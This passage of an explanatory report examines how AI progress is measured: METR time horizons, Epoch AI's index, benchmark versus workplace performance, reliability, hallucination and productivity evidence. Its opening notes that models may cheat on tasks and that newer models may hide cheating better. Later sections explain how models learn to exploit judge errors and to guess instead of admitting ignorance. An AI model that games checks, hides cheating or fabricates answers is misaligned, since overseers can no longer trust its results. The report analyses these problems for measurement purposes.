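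Undetected cheating can noticeably inflate a horizon. In the worked example, if a third of the successes on eight-hour tasks were cheats, counting them as failures would lower the success rate on those tasks from 23% to about 15% and the horizon from two hours to about 95 minutes. But cheating would make the trend too steep only if it went undetected more often in newer models than in older ones. That is possible, since a more capable model may be better at hiding it.

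### A tenfold increase is not always the same step

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's results for 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which models completed it, much as an exam board can judge a question by which students get it right. Then they compared that difficulty with the time a human needs.

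Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out when fitting it. It was more accurate than the standard curve on all 12 of their measures, and much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

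The statisticians also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among tasks longer than any in the suite. A jump from a working week to several months could then be surprisingly easy, or far harder than the jump from an hour to a day.

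The result also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons were very different. In tests of video understanding, the time a task took humans was a poor predictor of whether models succeeded. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to math puzzles solved by programming, describes such horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, not fixed properties of a model.

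### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI avoids human times altogether. Its index uses a similar logistic curve to estimate a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *α* is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. Software looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores together. Epoch AI can then compare models from different years that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models share benchmarks with each of them.

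The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Developers can publish only flattering results, a problem Epoch AI reduces by running its own tests and collecting independent ones. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this can still inflate scores.

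According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning training. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174. If the highest score had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, it would have reached about 168 by then. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of that pace, although one strong model does not establish a new trend.

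When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months.

### Does capability have a natural scale?

Although the two measures agree this well, their charts look very different. The index climbs in a fairly straight line, which seems to show steady progress, while the time horizon curves steeply upwards, which seems to show explosive growth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the charts show essentially the same trend on different scales, and that neither scale measures capability itself.

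To say that progress is speeding up or slowing down, we need a scale on which each step is the same size, like the degrees on a thermometer. Test scores usually don't have equal steps. If Alice gets six of ten questions right and Bob gets four, Alice is probably better at mathematics, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain on its index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the logistic curve that Epoch AI chose, and that other curves fit the benchmark results about as well.

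An hour of task length is not a unit of capability, even though hours themselves are equal units. When Lewis wrote, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, one company would have added more in less than three months than the entire earlier history of computing. Lewis suggests a simpler explanation. The time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady gains by the models become exponential gains in hours. In METR's suite, the horizon about doubles with each extra 6% or so in the overall score.

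This argument rules out any claim that AI has become "twice as capable", but not more specific claims. Someone deciding whether to give a model a four-hour programming task needs to know how often models complete such tasks, but doesn't need a universal scale of intelligence. The tenfold growth is also meaningful as a measure of the length of certain software tasks, but it doesn't show whether intelligence or the value of the work grew tenfold.

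### Ranking, improvement and acceleration

Lewis's criticism affects rankings least, because putting models in order does not require steps of equal size. Only large gaps between scores are trustworthy. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Which model is better depends on the mix of tests, and a high rank does not make a model good enough for a job. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models at the top of the index in November fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

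The evidence for continued improvement is very strong, at least in software and mathematics, and much of it doesn't depend on a scale for measuring capability. In June, Mythos 5 completed some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, then unreleased, "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgement mainly on one demanding test and on information from Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence than a full set of measurements, but it agrees with the rest of the evidence.

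Whether progress is accelerating is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well a straight line and various curves predicted later results on four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them: Epoch AI's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined mathematics score. The best explanation was that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to write working code, without outside tools, and developers may not have trained models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

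Lewis suspects that the tests changed as well as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's trend steepens at about the point where models finish its short, single-step tasks and move on to longer ones. Small gains in reliability compound over many steps. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% adds five points on a test of single steps but 25 points on tasks with ten independent steps. Steady progress could therefore appear to accelerate when tests use longer tasks.

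Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and it cannot explain away the gains themselves. But it does mean that the upward bends in the three measures are not independent evidence of acceleration. Progress in programming and mathematics has probably accelerated since 2024, though by how much is uncertain. There is much less evidence of acceleration in work that a computer cannot easily check.

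METR also estimated that capabilities inside Anthropic had advanced since October 2025 at about twice the pace of the previous 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). METR had unusual access to the company's internal data, so its estimate is more credible than an outsider's guess. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot yet check the estimate.

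## Why do models do worse at real work than on tests?

The best evidence of rapid progress comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but most paid work can't be checked this way. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks set by its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

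Part of the gap comes from how researchers build tests. Understanding AI points out that METR's benchmark, like most, uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easily verified. An office task may depend on a conversation from last month or a customer's unstated preference. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) added that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. A test therefore overstates the models' abilities unless it is more realistic than the exercises developers build, which is hard to achieve.

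### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable work

Reinforcement learning depends on reliable scores, and a program can provide them for enormous numbers of attempts at a piece of code.

Now suppose the task is to choose a research project. The result may take a year and also depends on staff, budget and luck. If good choices succeed 15% of the time and mediocre ones 10%, detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 700 projects of each kind. No developer can run that many year-long projects for each lesson it wants to teach a model.

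A developer could instead ask people, or another model, to judge the proposals straight away, but judges make mistakes. Suppose one proposal in ten is good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 proposals, the judge approves 90 good ones and 180 bad ones, so two-thirds of the rewarded proposals are bad. Training still improves the model's proposals at first, because a good proposal is more likely to win approval than a bad one. Later, however, the model learns to produce the kinds of bad proposals that win approval nearly every time, perhaps because they are confident and well written.

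Judges' scores are still useful, as the training of chatbots shows, and developers can give judges detailed marking schemes. But these scores cost more and are wrong more often than checks run by a program, and a model can learn to exploit the errors.

### Code that passes its tests may still be unusable

Even in programming, automatic checks cover only part of the job. METR (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, scoring its work once with the original programmers' tests and once by reading the code. The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its code was ready to use. It often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. Repairing the code that had passed would have taken a person another 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the human maintainers had averaged per task.

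That model is old, and the sample was tiny. But in March 2026 METR reported a similar problem with agents released up to late 2025. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR's November report, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks with no automatic check. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its research. Designing such an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how a model could score well without having the ability in question. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

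However, the models are improving. Newsroom America reports that newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a design can apparently come close to an acceptable standard without a busy researcher choosing to run it.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is harder to interpret because philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. A model whose scores differ from people's may be judging the arguments badly or just by different standards. The result on evaluation designs is stronger evidence, since the people who scored the designs were their intended users.

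METR has only a few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

### Can a model do the work of Epoch AI's staff?

In a broader test by Epoch AI, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from the organisation's own work. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. According to *The Epoch Brief* for October, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

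The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead, but no model could reliably meet the standards Epoch AI sets for its own work. Open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

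Such standards are hard to meet because finished work often has to be good in every important respect. A report with sound data and clear charts isn't fit to publish if its main finding is wrong. A model that also can't recognise better work is unlikely to revise its own.

The test was strict in that employees usually get comments from colleagues before they publish, and a person's first draft might also miss the standard. The result is therefore evidence against replacing Epoch AI's staff with unsupervised models, but weaker evidence of how much a model could contribute to a draft that a person then corrects.

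### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on paid freelance work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 completed projects in fields such as architecture, video, game design and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. The researchers gave the agents each client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

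The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, succeeded on nine (3.75%). METR's estimate of a 5.3-hour horizon for Opus 4.5 would suggest a success rate of roughly a third on 11.5-hour software tasks.

Much of that difference probably comes from the kind of work. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to inspect drawings, animations or sound, and METR found in its January note that time horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The freelance results show how badly software benchmarks predicted freelance work at the time, but they predate most of the progress of 2026, so current success rates may be much higher.

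### Are horizons at work 33 times shorter?

In November 2026 the author and investor Ramez Naam estimated a larger gap. He compared the length of task that models complete at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's benchmark implies for the same models. The benchmark length was 33 times the internal length at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. His other ratios imply internal lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

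Naam estimated each model's horizon from its score on Epoch AI's index rather than using METR's measurements directly. For OpenAI, multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives a horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80% success. If the curve is as steep as METR's usually are, the horizon at 50% success would be a little over 30 hours. This is plausible, since METR found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

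Naam's larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, are less believable because they use an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models of 1 September. That would imply a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks.

The benchmark and the company data also measure different things. METR gives every model the same tasks, with no help, and checks the results. In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, which may have removed much of the work that is hardest to check. If it used a similar method for its November report, *The jagged frontier*, its success rates may be too high for work in general.

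Other differences make the models look worse than they are. Some requests at work are impossible, for example because the necessary data don't exist. METR can remove a broken task from its suite, but a company's records may count an impossible one as a failure. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison, and even a small share of them has a large effect. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A model with an 80% horizon of 24 minutes on possible tasks, like the one in the previous section's worked example, would then have a measured horizon of about five minutes.

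A comparison at 50% success is less sensitive to this problem. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. A METR-style curve through that point and Naam's 12 minutes at 80% success gives a 50% horizon of about two hours. The table compares this with METR's horizon of a working week, then shows the comparison if 15% of the requests at OpenAI were impossible, an assumption made only for illustration.

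| Success rate | Benchmark horizon | Horizon at OpenAI | Gap | Horizon at OpenAI if 15% of requests are impossible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33-fold | 49 minutes | 8-fold |
| 50% | 40 hours | 2.1 hours | 19-fold | 3.3 hours | 12-fold |

The gap therefore depends heavily on assumptions that nobody outside OpenAI can check. The 80% horizon also falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, a small error in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. Even on the steeper curve used for the table, success rates five points higher would lengthen OpenAI's 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about 20.

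ErnestScribbler calculated that the benchmark figure could also be off by a factor of 2.3. Even if that error and the impossible requests both exaggerated the gap, it would still be roughly three- to fivefold. So Naam is very probably right that models do much less at work than the benchmark suggests, but his figure of 33 is far too precise.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved even as AI automates parts of the work. This fits Naam's argument, but it is harder to compare with other findings because it describes the pace of research, which can stay the same for many reasons even if agents handle longer tasks.

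Averages also hide large differences between tasks. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A computer can test much of that code, so a lack of automatic tests cannot fully explain the failures. Writing the code may also require knowledge about a large, unfamiliar system that a short request leaves out.

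### The arithmetic of reliability

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error. At 99% per step the chance is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. Moving from 95% to 99.9% per step means removing 49 of every 50 errors. Agents can repair some of their mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic for many tasks. But they show why an agent can impress in a demonstration and still be too unreliable to use as a product.

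Whether a company needs 98% reliability depends on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, and a person redoes the rest. If checking takes ten minutes, each task takes a person 16 minutes on average instead of 60. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 56, and the agent is hardly worth using. In a January note, METR says that some critical, hard-to-check tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. METR also warns that halving human interventions may not halve the labour, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

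Very high reliability is hard even to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. A model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, since a benchmark with 2% broken tasks cannot show that any model is 99% reliable.

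An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One agent with a 70% success rate might always complete the same 70% of tasks, so its users could learn what to give it. Another might have a 70% chance on every task, so it would complete the same task five times in a row only 17% of the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues measured whether agents repeat their successes, handle small changes in wording or conditions, predict when they are likely to be wrong, and avoid severe mistakes.

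A study published in February 2026 tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. It does not cover the strongest models of late 2026, but the distinction between capability and reliability still matters, because a developer can raise a model's average score by making it solve new tasks without making it more dependable on old ones.

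### Why models still invent answers

Fabricated answers are especially troublesome because they look like correct ones. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests encourage fabrication. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance.

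OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, looks slightly better if we count only correct answers, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues proposed penalising errors. If a wrong answer loses three points and a correct one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The model has to estimate that likelihood well, which is easier for a question about a date than for a business plan.

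Knowing more does not necessarily stop a model from making up answers. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% of the questions in its knowledge test correctly, the highest share of any model at the time. But when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining. Both tests are about a year old and don't let the model search for facts, so they overstate the risk for a current agent that can look things up. They suggest that developers can reduce fabrication considerably by training models to decline. Marcus's doubt that a solution would come soon has held up better than any claim that fabrication cannot be reduced.

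### A lag or a lasting limit?

Performance on real work may lag behind performance on tests by a year or two. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 19-fold gap is about 15 months of progress and a 33-fold gap is about 18. Inside OpenAI, the 50% horizon is about two hours, close to what METR measured for o3, a model from April 2025. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several task lengths.

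Naam disagrees that the lag is constant. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, and Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled from June. But on METR's trend, horizons grow only about 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap would not have tripled even if OpenAI's agents had not improved at all. Either the internal horizon shrank or Naam's benchmark estimates grew faster than METR's.

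The internal horizon can also mislead, because researchers choose what to delegate. Once an agent handles ten easy jobs well, a researcher may combine them into one long request and start delegating the awkward short jobs that remain. The success rate on short tasks could then fall even as the agent improves. A fixed set of realistic tasks, repeated with each new model, would measure improvement better than a company's changing workload.

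The other explanation is that the gap will last because reinforcement learning needs reliable scores. Games fit this explanation. *The Epoch Brief* reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a long strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. They had to make many linked decisions without help, so length alone doesn't prevent success when it is clear whether the player has won. But on the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

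Models may still learn judgement where reliable scores are scarce, because skills acquired on checkable tasks can carry over. On METR's evaluation designs, they progressed from "clearly below" to "borderline above the bar" in a single year. That is too little evidence for a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, but it does make a permanent limit unlikely. Reliability has improved slowly, however, so it is also unsafe to assume that performance on real work will trail benchmark performance by a constant margin.

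## Has generative AI raised productivity?

A model that falls short of professional standards on its own can still help a person who checks and corrects its work. Whether that help makes a country richer depends on whether it raises productivity, usually measured as output per hour worked. Researchers have found clear gains on some individual tasks, but the evidence is weaker for whole firms and weakest for national economies.

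### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) was the first large study of generative AI in a real workplace. The researchers followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gave them an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the workers could edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the assistant gradually, the researchers could compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it.

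With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, which means about 13% less labour per problem. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

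Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. Some of those habits lasted. During software outages, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster than they had before it was introduced.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found signs that an AI assistant can disrupt the work of top-performing agents. A workforce's average gain therefore depends on how many beginners it has, and 15% is a poor estimate of what experts would gain.

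### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 expert programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

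Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the programmers already knew the code well, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. But the programmers' mistaken belief is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. For example, Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% gain in productivity in late 2025, according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*. They may be right, but their impressions alone aren't enough to confirm the gain.

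METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

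Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time. But if the programmer leaves those three tasks out of a trial, the trial will show no saving.

Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall time saving at about 6%, or about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. These data cannot show how AI would have affected the time taken on the missing tasks.

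### From a faster task to a more productive firm

Speeding up one task a lot can raise a worker's overall productivity only a little. If a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI halves that time, the programmer saves 15% of the week. The firm may gain even less if every release has to wait for a security review, because faster coding then only lengthens the queue for the reviewers.

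Many employees also use AI rarely or not at all. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a tracker's estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. *The Great AI Paradox* reports an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that users save 5.4% of their weekly hours, a gain of only 1.1% across the economy. That estimate relies on workers' own reports, so it could be wrong in the same way as the beliefs of the programmers in METR's study.

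Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks and university researchers surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. According to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, 69% of the businesses used AI, with shares ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, but the executives saw little effect so far on employment or revenue per worker. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed analyzed 490,000 calls between companies and their investors and found, in the words of Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fed study*, that AI productivity had surged "only in talk".

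### Pay and jobs in Denmark

The most detailed evidence on workers comes from Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software development, accounting, journalism and teaching.

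They compared how pay changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users. If both groups' pay rose by 5% after ChatGPT appeared, for instance, the estimated effect would be zero. The actual estimates for pay and hours were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

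This was not because employers had ignored the technology. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried one at work and 19% said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with these programmes had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use.

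Productivity may have risen even though pay did not, because firms can keep the gains as profit or pass them on to customers through lower prices. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Their pay data end in December 2024, before capable agents were widely available. The study is therefore good evidence that two years of chatbots had not changed Danish workers' pay or hours, but it does not cover the effects of agents since then.

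Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Pay for the users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than for other employed workers, but they were too few to raise the average. People who switch to better jobs may be unusually ambitious, so the chatbot may not have caused the move.

Young workers are the main exception to the picture of little change. Quartz reports that the number of employed US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its 2022 peak and September 2025, while the number of older developers kept growing. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations. But the decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which counts against the explanation that firms replaced beginners with AI. Firms might still have cut hiring because they expected to need fewer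 beginners later. In the survey reported by Stanford HAI, a third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and almost half expected little or no change.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu worked out what gains on single tasks could add up to. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

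gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

A household budget works the same way. If a family spends 5% of its income on heating and heating becomes 20% cheaper, the family can buy the same things and save 1% of its income.

Acemoglu calculated the share of tasks by multiplying two estimates. One was that AI could help with tasks worth 19.9% of GDP, and the other was that using it would be profitable in 23% of such cases, which gives about 4.6%. He then averaged the results of two experiments to estimate that AI cuts labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

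Doubling any one of these inputs doubles the result, so the least certain inputs matter most. In *AI and Growth*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Aghion and Bunel (2024) found published estimates of the exposed share ranging from 18.5% to 68%. They considered 23% to 80% reasonable for the profitable share, and 27% to 40% for the labour saving. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many tasks AI will affect, and much less about how much it helps with each.

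Acemoglu's 23% is probably too low. It comes from a study of computer vision (the analysis of images) that used the prices of the time, so applying it to the next ten years assumes that AI will get no cheaper. The price of a given level of performance from language models has been falling about 13-fold a year. But firms also have to pay people to install the systems and check their output, and those costs are unlikely to fall nearly as fast.

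Aghion and Bunel preferred an exposed share of 60%, a profitable share of 50%, a labour saving of 40% and a labour share of 57%. Multiplying these gives 6.8% over ten years, or about 0.68 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their inputs have weaknesses too. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and they assume that the corresponding share of GDP is similar. The 40% includes an experiment in which programmers wrote a simple web server, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so narrow.

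The table applies the formula to several sets of inputs. The second row changes only Acemoglu's profitable share, and the last is an illustration in which AI cuts labour costs by 70% in half of all tasks.

| Inputs | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Acemoglu, but profitable in 80% of exposed tasks | 15.9% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 0.23 |
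| Aghion and Bunel, preferred | 30% | 22.8% | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, upper end | 54.4% | 22.8% | 12.4% | 1.24 |
| Half of all tasks, 70% less labour | 50% | 39.9% | 20% | 2.0 |

The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, so the last row is a rough estimate. Its assumptions go far beyond what the workplace studies support, yet they add only two percentage points to annual growth. That would double the growth rate of an economy now growing by 2% a year, but 4% is still far below the 10–20% a year that Amodei considers possible.

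Other economists using this method get results between Acemoglu's and the upper end of the table. The OECD's Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to the abstract discussed in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* ("Miracle or myth?", 2025). Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations. The estimated gain starts at about 0.01 points a year, peaks at around 0.2 in the early 2030s and leaves GDP 1.5% higher by 2035.

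### What the formula leaves out

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu sets aside research, which it considers the most important channel. Faster discovery raises growth every year, whereas a cheaper customer-service call is a one-time saving. The essay suggests that wider use of AI in research could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also left research out of their calculation. They agree that it could matter a great deal, but point out that someone still has to test each proposed new material in a laboratory.

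Jones and Tonetti also point out that an estimate of a one-time saving leaves out most of the benefit, which comes from later improvements in the machine. A firm switches a task from a person to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap, say at $10 per task, so it saves nothing on the first day. If the machine's cost then halves every year, the firm saves $5 per task after one year and $7.50 after two.

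But the firm can never save more than the original $10, and the tasks that machines do badly still have to be done. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Suppose developing a drug takes equal amounts of analysis and laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast, the same staff can develop 82% more drugs. If AI makes the analysis instantaneous, they can develop only twice as many, unless the laboratory work also gets faster.

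### What the national statistics show

US productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But a single quarter means little, since the bureau first estimated growth at 3.6% for that quarter and 1.4% for the one before, Newsroom America reported.

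Longer periods are more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the recent rate is a return to normal after a weak decade. In manufacturing, productivity fell slightly over the past year.

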